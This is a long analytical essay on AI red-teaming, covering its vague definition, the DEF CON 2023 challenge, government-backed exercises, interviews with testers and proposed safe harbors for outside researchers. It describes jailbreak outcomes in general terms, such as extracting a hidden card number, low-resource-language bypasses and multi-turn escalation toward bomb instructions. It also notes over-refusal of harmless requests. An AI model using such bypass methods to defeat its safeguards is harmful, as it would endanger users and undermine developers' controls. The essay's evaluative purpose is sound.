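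However, the papers are weaker evidence than the six exercises that the term is vague. Feffer and colleagues write that researchers used many approaches and "have all described them as red-teaming." But Feffer and colleagues also searched for "jailbreak," a term for a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. They explain in a footnote that they included this work because its techniques are similar in spirit. Some of the variety in the table therefore comes from their decision about what to count.

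The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. A company might want a phishing message to train its staff, and a teacher might want insecure code for students to repair, so context matters even for some of the harms they call consentive. The researchers accept that the two types are ends of a spectrum, but they don't report how often two people would classify the same paper the same way. Still, dissentive papers would remain the majority unless at least 25 of the 69 were moved to the consentive group.

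The researchers conclude from these counts that "undue effort" has gone into dissentive risks, at the expense of harms that nobody would accept. They cite tests by Röttger and colleagues in which models had become so cautious that they refused harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke. Over-caution is a real problem, but the counts do not establish that the effort was undue. To show that, the researchers would need a view about the right share of effort for each type of risk, and they say elsewhere in the study that they do not rank one type of red-teaming above another.

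They also give a reason to doubt that the papers reflect concern about disputed harms at all. Researchers often ask for bomb-making instructions because developers have promised that their models will refuse, so any answer shows that the safeguards are brittle. A researcher who uses that prompt may care very little about bombs. Many of the 69 papers could be studies of how well safeguards hold that use a disputed harm as a convenient test.

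Developers mostly took little public action on the problems such papers revealed. In one exception, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT disclose its training data, told OpenAI, and published 90 days later. Only after they published did the company make the attack harder and change its terms of use to forbid it. Feffer and colleagues conclude that if governments require red-teaming before release, they should also require a procedure for fixing the problems it finds.

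### What companies and others told NIST

In December 2023, NIST asked the public how it should carry out its duties under the order, including the guidelines on red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues analyzed the replies, which came mostly from individuals and civil society organizations, though many came from industry. Companies experienced in red-teaming and their critics both asked for a clearer definition. Google complained that people often used the term as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing, which was confusing and might be counterproductive. The Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large American companies, asked for global standards, and Meta wanted NIST to collect examples of good practice.

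These requests are better evidence of vagueness than the researchers' own reading of the papers, because companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The analysis is limited because the researchers quote selected comments and do not count how many people took each position. They also note that small companies' replies often resembled sales pitches for their own products, so some of those asking for standards hoped to sell products that would help meet them.

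Several commenters, including OpenAI and Mozilla, asked NIST to distinguish testing a model from testing a whole system, which includes the interface, the data and the other software around the model. OpenAI said it would repeat its red-teaming of ChatGPT after changing the interface even if the model stayed the same, which a rule that mentioned only models would not require.

Companies and civil society groups agreed that a definition was needed but disagreed about who should do the testing. Google wanted flexible guidelines that would call for outside red-teamers only "where necessary and technologically feasible," but did not explain how to judge feasibility. It also thought companies need not publish most flaws they found unless users had to act or had already been harmed by someone exploiting the flaw. Intel proposed starting with technical specialists and adding experts in other fields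 as needed. Civil society groups wanted outsiders involved from the start. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked for red teams that represent both a system's expected users and people skilled at breaking models.

Feffer and colleagues read the companies' caution as an attempt to deflect responsibility. Concerns about cost and security are more innocent explanations, and the comments alone don't show which motives the companies had. They do show that large developers wanted NIST to define red-teaming but leave them considerable freedom over who did it and what the public learned.

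Many individuals instead objected that companies had trained AI on artists' and writers' work without consent. No prompt can fix that, because the complaint is about how the companies obtained their data.

Later accounts suggest that the meaning of "red-teaming" remained unsettled. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, calls the practice "nascent and rapidly evolving." In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at contracting firms described the work as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while a risk manager compared it to content moderation done in advance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also reports a lack of consensus on scope, structure and criteria, but in almost the same words as the 2024 study, so it adds little independent support. In an experimental follow-up, *On the Framing Effect of AI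 Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues found wide variation in the instructions behind 228 exercises and methods, though they too had to rely on public reports.

### What the charge of security theater covers

The researchers write that gestures toward red-teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater," a phrase for which they cite an article about American airport screening. This charge is more limited than readers could easily infer from the question in the study's title, whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater." The researchers are criticizing how people present the practice, and they say only that this comes close to security theater. They also restrict the charge to red-teaming as public documents define it, and allow that companies may use it effectively in private.

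The case against treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk is strong. Each exercise reviewed covered a limited set of flaws, and a method that catches offensive replies may not catch a model's ability to write phishing messages. No red team can address some problems, such as the environmental harm from running the models or algorithmic monoculture, in which many organizations rely on the same system. If every employer in a city screens applicants with one model, a person it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply, even though each employer's copy behaves as it did in testing.

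It is less clear whether anyone had claimed that red-teaming was a cure for every risk. The researchers say officials and companies treat it as a key part of their plans, which is a more modest position. The White House had called the July commitments a first step and asked for legislation to follow.

Feffer and colleagues go further, writing that the current framing serves more to "assuage regulators" and other worried parties than to offer a concrete solution. This claim is close to the displacement argument, but their evidence does not support it well. Research papers and reports of exercises cannot show whether an official felt reassured. The comments to NIST came from people trying to influence a regulator, many of whom asked it to do more. The study is much better evidence that red-teaming is insufficient and that developers control what the public learns about it.

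### Two meanings of "narrow"

Critics agree that red-teaming is narrow but disagree about what it leaves out. Feffer and colleagues think research has focused too much on disputed harms and too little on undisputed ones, such as leaks and insecure code. Others, including Fazelpour and colleagues, worry that tests leave out social harms such as discrimination, which the order's interim reporting list also omitted.

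The two complaints are partly about different things, since the Carnegie Mellon group counted research papers while the others looked at what governments asked for and what developers chose to test. "Dissentive" is also much broader than "social." A researcher who makes a chatbot print a slur has done dissentive work on hate speech, but has learned nothing about whether a hiring tool passes fewer applicants from one group than another. Researchers could easily have written dozens of papers on offensive text and almost none on discrimination in decisions, but the published totals can't show whether this happened because they combine hate speech with bomb-making and sexual images.

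Acting on the complaints would still mean competing uses of a testing budget. People dispute what counts as unfair treatment, so a developer that moved its effort toward undisputed harms might test less for discrimination. Friedler and colleagues offer a way to resolve this conflict in their policy brief, arguing that red-teaming suits well-defined flaws and that disputed outcomes need other methods as well. Feffer and colleagues also recommend audits and impact assessments, and they want people from marginalized groups to take part in red-teaming. If other methods supplement red-teaming in this way, a red team can ignore discrimination without doing harm, provided that someone else is responsible for finding it.

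Anthropic may already divide the work this way. Developers report tests of a new model in documents called system cards. The contents list of one Anthropic system card places political bias and a benchmark for social bias among the ordinary evaluations. The heading "External Red Teaming" appears under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anyone who looked only at the red-teaming would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had not tested for bias. Still, at least under that heading, outside testers are attacking the model to find a security problem.

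### Applying the question bank to GPT-6 Astra

Feffer and colleagues turned their findings into a bank of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. They call it a starting point rather than finished guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gives an idea of how much the questions would add. It accompanied the September 2026 release of a model that OpenAI said was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability on the company's own scale. One section describes the work of four private organizations that tried to jailbreak the model before release.

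| Question | What OpenAI states | What that section leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| What did they test? | Astra together with its safeguards | Which version of the model |
| Which flaw did they look for? | Jailbreaks that unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the task | Which subjects they covered besides cybersecurity |
| What counted as success? | Gaining forbidden help without losing much capability | The scores that separated success from failure |
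| Who were the testers? | Four organizations with experience of OpenAI's models | Their names, numbers, expertise and pay |
| What did they have to work with? | Human skill, automated tools, and feedback on which safeguard had blocked them | Hours, computing power and instructions |
| What did they find? | No jailbreaks that met the criteria | How many weaker ones they found, and whether they may publish their own accounts |
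| Who fixes the problems? | A rapid-remediation process | Who runs it, and who checks the fixes |

In some respects this improves on the exercises of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI names a specific flaw, whereas earlier organizers asked for anything harmful, and it describes a way of measuring success. For cybersecurity, it checks how well a jailbroken model performs on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. The testers also had better access than ordinary users.

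The missing threshold is the most serious gap because the headline result depends on it. If a tester found a prompt that made Astra help with forbidden hacking but halved its score on ExploitBench, a reader could not tell whether OpenAI would count that as a successful jailbreak. "No jailbreaks that met these criteria" could describe a model that nobody broke, or one that testers broke repeatedly in ways that did not meet the criteria.

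In another part of the card, OpenAI reports that its own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and that it then took steps to block them. Both results can be true. OpenAI's team could read the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary outside access does not reveal, and the four organizations may have started work after the fixes. But a reader who saw only the outsiders' result would get a more favorable impression of the safeguards.

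The card also contains a partial answer to the question about resources. One portion of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100 chips or their equivalent. That is more than eight days of continuous running on a thousand such chips, and it excludes the computing that the attacking models needed. A university that wanted to repeat the work would know that it needed a very large budget, but the section about the four organizations gives neither their hours nor their costs.

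OpenAI describes its account of the safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, with details that might help attackers removed. That could justify withholding the successful prompts, but not the number of testers, their pay or the days they worked, which would be of little use to attackers.

The last question in the bank is about "the mechanisms of accountability." OpenAI answers it elsewhere in the card. The internal report went to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

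## What observers and interviewers saw in practice

Feffer and colleagues worked mostly from documents organizers wrote about their own exercises. Other researchers observed red-teaming or interviewed the people who did it. These researchers' accounts are better evidence of who made the decisions, and they show that governments as well as developers can keep results from the public.

### DEF CON, August 2023

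The Generative Red Team challenge had 2,244 participants, according to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. On average, each exchanged about 74 messages with the chatbots. Eight developers supplied models, including Cohere and Meta, which had not been on the White House's list in May.

Researchers from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance attended the event. Friedler and colleagues describe the space as always full, with long lines outside. Each participant had a 50-minute slot, and some came back for more. They worked on 21 challenges, each of which drew more than 1,000 submissions. The most popular challenge, extracting a hidden credit card number, drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which over 1,000 succeeded.

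Judges accepted about half of all submissions. This figure measures how often the judges agreed with the testers, not how often the chatbots failed. People presumably submitted an exchange only when they thought it had worked, so someone who spent 50 minutes without success added nothing to the total.

The organizers wrote all 21 challenges in advance. Testers could discover new ways to cause a listed harm, but they could not add a harm to the list. If someone trying to extract the card number noticed that the chatbot discouraged lonely users from calling their friends, they had nowhere to submit it unless a challenge covered it, and because time was limited, they had good reason to move on. Friedler and colleagues conclude that the format ruled out finding "unknown unknowns," meaning failures nobody had thought to look for. Some participants told them that an exercise with this restriction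 was not really red-teaming.

The restriction was practical because the judges faced more than 21,000 submissions and could score them consistently only if they knew what to look for. An organizer who also wants to catch unexpected failures has to accept some findings that the judges will disagree about.

The event worked better as public education. Singh and colleagues argue that public exercises teach people to use AI models while staying aware of how the models fail. The crowds in Las Vegas suggest that many people wanted to learn this, although attendance figures don't measure what they learned. The experts were still working out what red-teaming an AI system includes and how to do it. Friedler and colleagues report that nearly every conversation among them, on stage and in the hallways, came back to those questions.

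The organizers published their own report in 2024, covering information integrity, privacy and societal harm, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The report's main finding, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, was that people found it hard to trick the chatbots into breaking their rules but easy to lead them into inaccuracies. This is consistent with the more than 1,000 stolen card numbers, because a difficult trick will still work many times if enough people try it. But the finding counts against the view that AI risk comes mainly from attackers, since an inaccurate answer can also mislead an ordinary user.

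It is harder to learn what the developers did with the results. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organizers shared them with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. The organizers also released a dataset of conversations in which the chatbots had produced harmful content. The dataset records what the models wrote in August 2023, so it cannot show which flaws their developers later fixed. Someone could try the successful prompts on later versions, but a model that now refuses them might do so because of unrelated retraining.

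Hackers at the first event had looked for one-off prompts that produced bad output, but the organizers changed the format for DEF CON 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls the second event "less flashy and more procedural." *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an open-ended bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn money, a hacker had to show that the institute needed to tell the public more about the model's purpose, capabilities or dangers. A panel from OLMo's own safety program then ruled on changes to the model's documentation.

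This format dealt with two weaknesses of the 2023 event. Testers could raise harms that nobody had listed, and a successful finding could change what the developer told the public. However, the panel that decided whether an outsider's proposed harm counted worked for the developer.

### Government-backed exercises in late 2024

In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's nonprofit, ran three exercises with government partners. Kennedy and colleagues, who include some of the organizers, describe the exercises as an answer to two criticisms of in-house testing: that developers' red teams lack diversity and favor the developers' own categories of harm, and that standard lists of harms are too general to apply to a particular country or product.

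The first exercise was an online pilot for a NIST program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It ran in September and October, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a trivial harm, but they are as easy to judge as a leaked card number. The pilot opened testing to more people but gave them little more choice about what to test, because the program had already defined the three scenarios.

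The second took place during CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security held in Arlington, Virginia, on October 24–26. Humane Intelligence chose the testers from the 30 people who had scored highest in the NIST pilot and divided them into two teams. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which puts the number of researchers at around 40, lists the targets:

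- Llama, Meta's openly available language model
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
- Synthesia's generator of video avatars
- a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco

The testers had to attack these products and assess a government document, NIST's AI 600-1, which lists the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them. They found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also reportedly found some of NIST's categories too vague to be useful.

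The participants wrote a report on all this, but nobody published it. One of them confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that it was January 2025 at the time and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. An article in WIRED made the story widely known that August. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, several people familiar with the matter said that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

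There is strong evidence that the report went unpublished, but weaker evidence about why. WIRED's sources were unnamed, and their accounts differed. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too, so the change of president may have worsened an existing reluctance.

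The new administration called for much the same kind of testing in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, which suggests that any political objection was to the report's subjects rather than to red-teaming itself.

The case complicates the critics' argument about control, because it shows that taking testing away from developers does not guarantee that the public will see the results. Outsiders did the testing, a public agency was involved, and the companies had volunteered. Company representatives attended, so the makers of the four products may well have learned about the flaws. A business that had built a Gujarati customer-service tool on Llama had no such opportunity. A year later, a paper by Kennedy and colleagues still referred to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" and described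 the design of the exercise without listing any vulnerabilities. The organizers would have needed an agreement on publication before the testing began, ideally one that the government could not set aside.

Singapore's exercise had a better outcome. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran it to correct the Western focus of most red-teaming. Participants from nine countries tested models for bias in their own languages and cultures, in person and online. The in-person part took place on November 3–5, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). Kennedy and colleagues report that the data helped build new tests and revealed problems that the Singapore government is now pursuing.

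IMDA has continued the series, and its *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) gives early findings from the latest round. In one comparison, testers tried to make an AI system reveal information it was supposed to protect. They needed 58 techniques and 65 minutes in English, but in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, they succeeded at once by asking whether the system knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the system had been trained on too little Khmer to recognize "special words" and "protected information" as the same thing. This is a single comparison, and IMDA promised a fuller report later in 2026, but it fits what the CAMLIS testers found with Llama. A developer that tested only in English could honestly report that its safeguards were hard to break, even if they gave Khmer speakers almost no protection.

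### Whom the interviewers reached

Much red-teaming happens inside companies, so researchers have mostly had to ask the people who do it about their work. Public events are the easiest kind to watch. Singh and colleagues observed three of them, conducted interviews and surveyed the literature. They began with DEF CON and also followed smaller projects. In one, election officials and other experts compared five models' answers to the same questions about voting. Another, in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red-teaming with trying out uses of AI in areas important to Black residents' lives.

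Two later studies used only interviews. *Organization Matters* covers people who test generative AI in China. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) covers people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

| Study | Interviews | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 26 | Practitioners and participants in public events |
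| *Organization Matters* | 17 | Testers, engineers, managers and researchers in China, more than half with under a year's experience |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 | Makers and users of datasets in eight countries, including 15 PhD students |

Interviews can show how a decision was made, what reasons people gave for it and what they left out of their official reports, but these studies cannot establish how common a problem is, because none used a random sample of red-teamers and no full list of red-teamers exists to sample from. *Organization Matters* recruited partly by asking early participants to recommend others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited the creators of the most widely used datasets. Only 3 of the 16 they approached in industry (19%) agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%).

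Confidentiality probably explains part of that difference. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because companies red-team in private and academics usually keep their projects confidential until publication. The people who test the largest models before release are therefore the hardest to interview, although their work matters most to the critics' argument.

The study by Singh and colleagues has two further limits. Many of its interviews date from the second half of 2023, when the field was very new. The researchers also say they share a commitment to preventing social harms from AI, and the Alliance had helped to host the event they studied. The quotations are still genuine, but a team of weapons specialists might have asked different questions.

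### What testers thought they were doing

The practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what counted as red-teaming. Some from computer security wanted to keep the older meaning. One, whom the researchers call Gavin, said that colleagues became "really salty" when people applied the term to fairness or transparency. Another, called Will, thought that much so-called red-teaming of generative AI was ordinary checking that a company should have finished before release, whereas a red team existed to find "the stuff you haven't considered." Others preferred to experiment first and settle the definition later.

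This was partly a dispute about professional territory, but it also affected which harms testers looked for. Sam, who worked on responsible AI at a company, disliked calling content tests red-teaming because the term cast the company's users as the enemy. Paras, who had been drawn into red-teaming from similar work, said that testers behave like hostile users and rarely like normal ones, and that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

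Singh and colleagues warn against treating red-teaming data as a measure of how models behave in normal use. If testers break a model in 300 of 1,000 hostile attempts, that rate does not show how often the model will harm people who ask for recipes or medical advice. An algorithm auditor called David gave the example of a model that draws every nurse as a white woman. That matters less if nobody uses the model to draw nurses, and only research on actual use can show whether people do. David wanted an imaginative exercise before release, followed by a study of how the system affected people.

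Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found a different split, which they trace to people's training. Twenty of their 22 interviewees treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They wanted to cover as much of it as they could and count how many attacks succeeded. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as recognizing predefined kinds of bad content, such as hate speech.

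Neither approach requires testers to ask who would be hurt. The interviewees tended to consider risks to a general population and seldom to particular groups such as teenagers or older people. Nineteen of the 22 also tested only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. One who studied longer conversations explained that a model might refuse to answer a direct question about building a bomb, then give detailed instructions after several innocent-looking steps. Single-exchange tests can miss this kind of failure, which red-teaming is supposed to be good at finding, so the study supports the charge that red-teaming is insufficient even for harms unrelated to discrimination.

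Developers had reasons to rely on red-teaming despite these problems. Jasmine, who worked on AI safety in industry, told Singh and colleagues that it made up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models. Her account suggests that companies adopted red-teaming because they had nothing better. They may also have wanted to reassure regulators. One employee's account cannot rule that out, particularly since the people who run the tests may not know why executives advertise them.

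### Who decided what counted as harm

Testers cannot report a failure without some idea of how the model should have behaved. Emily, who helped organize a public competition, told Singh and colleagues that a failure was a case that a human would say should not have happened. Emily also said, "we cannot really define for other people what is safe," and gave this as a reason for involving the public.

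Singh and colleagues use Google's Gemini to show how quickly such judgments become contentious. In February 2024, the model depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google had apparently tried to correct image generators' tendency to show, for instance, only white men as chief executives. Some critics objected to the historical error, others to any attempt to correct bias. A red team could have produced the pictures in minutes but could not have said which correction the public would accept.

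Testers often took their definition of harm from someone else. Ten of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing datasets, and so generally adopted their categories. One took malicious questions from a dataset with 14 categories of harm. Another used a program to detect offensive replies, and described the result as an "inherited definition of toxicity." Few questioned these definitions, although one interviewee removed 100 prompts about copyright because the labels did not match his understanding of the law.

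The perspectives of those who chose for themselves shaped the results. One prioritized illegal activities over fake news about celebrities because he thought illegal activities were more serious. Another was studying stigma, meaning prejudice against people with some condition or characteristic. He asked people for examples and consulted earlier research, then kept only the examples that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third could not decide whether a prompt about smoking marijuana was harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

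These are sensible people making the choices the work requires, and most are students with no power over a major developer. But if a company later adopts the stigma dataset, it may end up testing a product for India against prejudices that seemed plausible to a team thinking about Americans. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on their red-teaming, so nobody else was well placed to object to those choices.

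The interviews with testers in China show another way to narrow a test. One outside expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion, and had to write prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. A tester at a social media company worked in a team of four that divided up a similar list. The members discussed only their assigned keywords and had no broader goal. A chatbot could pass such a test and still give dangerous medical advice, as long as it avoided the listed terms.

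This evidence counts against the view that law is the cure for weak testing. The state had defined harm and companies were complying, so testers looked for little outside that definition. An engineer at an online retailer said the company planned to avoid being the least compliant firm and "aim to be the second least," which would keep regulators' attention on someone else.

Chinese rules on AI include political censorship, so an American anti-discrimination law might not have the same effect. But whatever a law covers, if the regulator checks a fixed list, a company has little reason to pay for tests of anything else. The critics' proposal to combine red-teaming with audits and impact assessments would help only if those methods did not become fixed lists too.

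### Testing a finished product

Most of the practitioners in the study by Singh and colleagues wanted red-teaming to come shortly before release and after other checks, mainly for practical reasons. Testers who know what a product will do, and for whom, can choose more realistic attacks. Jasmine's team red-teamed only major releases because testing every small change would have cost too much and slowed the developers down. Developers cannot recall copies of a model that anyone can download, so release is the last opportunity to catch problems.

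Singh and colleagues found that public events invited people to evaluate systems that companies had already built, without giving them a way to shape systems still in development. They regard this as an imbalance of power. At DEF CON, for example, a participant could show that a chatbot would pose as a therapist but had no say in whether the company should offer a chatbot to people in distress. Because anyone could observe the design of the events, this finding depends less than most on who agreed to an interview. Companies may still consult the public earlier in other ways.

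*Organization Matters* shows how the same timing affects employees and contractors. The researchers revised their questions after two interviews, then interviewed 15 more people. Eleven of them said red-teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem could be expensive and cause a delay, so managers had a reason not to want one found.

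One contractor described testing an AI weather prediction system. The testers used it to create false reports of weather disasters, which the leaders at first thought might make good promotional material. The testers then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defending engineers, known as the blue team, had no way to fix the flaw. The leaders, who the contractor said "want the blue team to win," were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

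Another contractor told a similar story about a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. He said the pressure built from the start, and by the fifth day the boss had hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. The two men may have been colleagues describing the same incident, since both worked for outside testing firms, both teams had six members, and the second man discussed false weather warnings elsewhere in his interview. Even one incident shows that managers can suppress a red team's findings, but these accounts don't establish that they do so in two projects out of 15.

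Another engineer tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup. Early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the company developing the app under pressure, and staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Apple could keep the app out of its store, a consequence that the weather project's testers could not impose. This is close to what the critics mean by accountability, although the outside authority was a private company with its own commercial interests.

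The testers' low status made them easier to resist. They were often students, recent graduates or women with little authority, and one red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said her managers had gradually moved the work of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained about how it affected them. Gillespie and colleagues had warned of harm to testers mostly by analogy with content moderation, and these interviews give direct but limited evidence of that harm. They also suggest a link between working conditions and the quality of the test, since an intern is in a weak position to insist that a senior engineer's design is unsafe.

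The researchers recommend starting red-teaming earlier and continuing it throughout development, when changes are cheaper and criticism is less threatening. This conflicts with the practitioners' wish to wait until they know how people will use a product. The conflict is greatest if red-teaming means typing prompts into a chatbot, because that can't start until the chatbot exists. The older exercise of assuming that a plan has failed and looking for the causes needs only a plan. A hospital could ask nurses and patients to do this for a proposed chatbot before buying it, when they could still recommend against the purchase.

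## Who may test a model, and on whose terms

Interviewers can learn only a little about how managers influence tests inside a company. Developers' control over outside testers is better documented, because companies publish their terms of service and some evaluators publish the conditions they worked under. The claim about developer control is therefore easier to check than the claim that red-teaming displaces law.

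### How a developer can shape a test

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an unreleased chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice to teenagers. The developer can turn the team away and choose another. If it accepts the team, it decides which version of the model to provide, and whether the testers may only type prompts or may also read the model's hidden reasoning and switch off its filters. It sets the deadline and can rule out some topics. A confidentiality agreement may prevent the testers from comparing notes with other researchers, and the developer may ask to edit their report. The developer also decides what to change in response to the results.

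Any of these decisions may have a good reason. A model without filters, for instance, would be dangerous if a tester leaked it. But a reader who doesn't know the terms of a test cannot interpret its result. "No dangerous advice found" is much weaker evidence after two days of typing prompts than after six weeks with full access.

Raji, Xu and colleagues made the same point about audits in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the year before the White House took up red-teaming. They wrote that if a company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few duties after the audit, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself.

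Two of their examples are audits of hiring tools. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired an auditor who reviewed the documentation for just one assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask. An auditor under either arrangement could easily miss that a tool passes far fewer applicants from one group than from another.

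The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, interviewed 16 experts for its 2024 report *Under the Radar?* and found similar weaknesses in tests of general-purpose AI. Developers could choose the evaluations that suited them, and a small change to a model after testing could alter its behavior unpredictably. An outside team can therefore carefully test a version that the public never uses.

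### What the terms of service prohibited in 2024

A developer has less control over who tests a model after release, because anyone with an account can type prompts, but it can still close the account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024). One of the paper's 23 authors, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, had also worked on the policy brief by Friedler and colleagues.

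All seven companies except Cohere had terms that prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards. Red-teamers use these methods, so a researcher who tried them without permission risked losing their account or being sued. Some companies promised not to pursue certain testers, but these promises mostly covered people looking for traditional security problems, such as a way into other people's accounts.

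| Company | Protection for outside testers | Explained to users why it blocked them | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, if Anthropic judged it to be in good faith | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy research on Llama 2, if Meta judged it to be in good faith | No | No |
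| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but its policy allowed adversarial tests if testers reported harmful output | No | No |

OpenAI added the protection for safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, which suggests that companies will loosen their terms when researchers press them. The researchers still found the protection's scope unclear. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so testers could not know beforehand whether they would be protected.

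The companies imposed these restrictions to deter misuse, which is an understandable aim. A request for instructions to make a weapon looks the same whether it comes from a safety researcher or someone who wants the weapon. If the terms allowed anyone to attempt a jailbreak, a company would find it harder to remove people who meant harm.

The restrictions nonetheless affected researchers. Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or what prompted them.

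They did describe one case, in which an artist found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. In its terms, Midjourney warned customers who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

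A company can discourage research without suspending many people, because researchers often need the same account for other projects and have a lot to lose from one risky test. Longpre and colleagues describe people delaying work, sharing findings only with close contacts, and choosing mild attacks over more dangerous ones. Much of the research concentrated on Llama, which people can download and attack on their own machines, and on OpenAI's models, which were capable, widely used and easy to access through an API. Many researchers still hesitated to red-team OpenAI's models, even though the company often enforced its rules loosely.

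This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. As they point out, it leaves out people who had decided against doing such research, so it may understate the deterrence. But the authors were campaigning for a policy change, and their discussions can't show how many studies the terms prevented.

### The proposed safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises: a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against suspensions.

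American law may give companies grounds to sue researchers who test their models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorized access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers breaking technical locks on copyrighted material. Whether tricking a chatbot violates either law is complicated, and a researcher might have to pay a lawyer to argue it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

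Under the legal safe harbor, a company would give up such claims against anyone who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. The researcher would have to:

- test only the systems the rules covered
- avoid harming users or looking at other people's data
- report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days

The company could still sue someone who broke the rules, but it could not be the only judge of good faith. Protection would depend on what a person had done, so a criminal could not get it just by claiming to be a researcher. The company's promise could not shield testers from criminal law. In some places it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, even for a test, so governments would have to protect those testers.

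The technical safe harbor protects researchers' access, since a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost it. In one version, a researcher registers a project in advance, giving names, institution, topic and dates. If the company's software flags the account, staff compare the prompts with the registered plan. An unregistered account can lose access immediately. If a registered researcher loses access, the company has to give its reasons, and the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who follows published criteria and a deadline such as 30 days.

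In another version, universities or nonprofits approve the researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data.

Registration addresses much of the concern about misuse, because an attacker would have to give a name and persuade an institution to vouch for the project. It would not stop someone with a real university post from abusing their access. Longpre and colleagues expected the benefits to outweigh such risks but acknowledged that the trade-off needed more empirical study.

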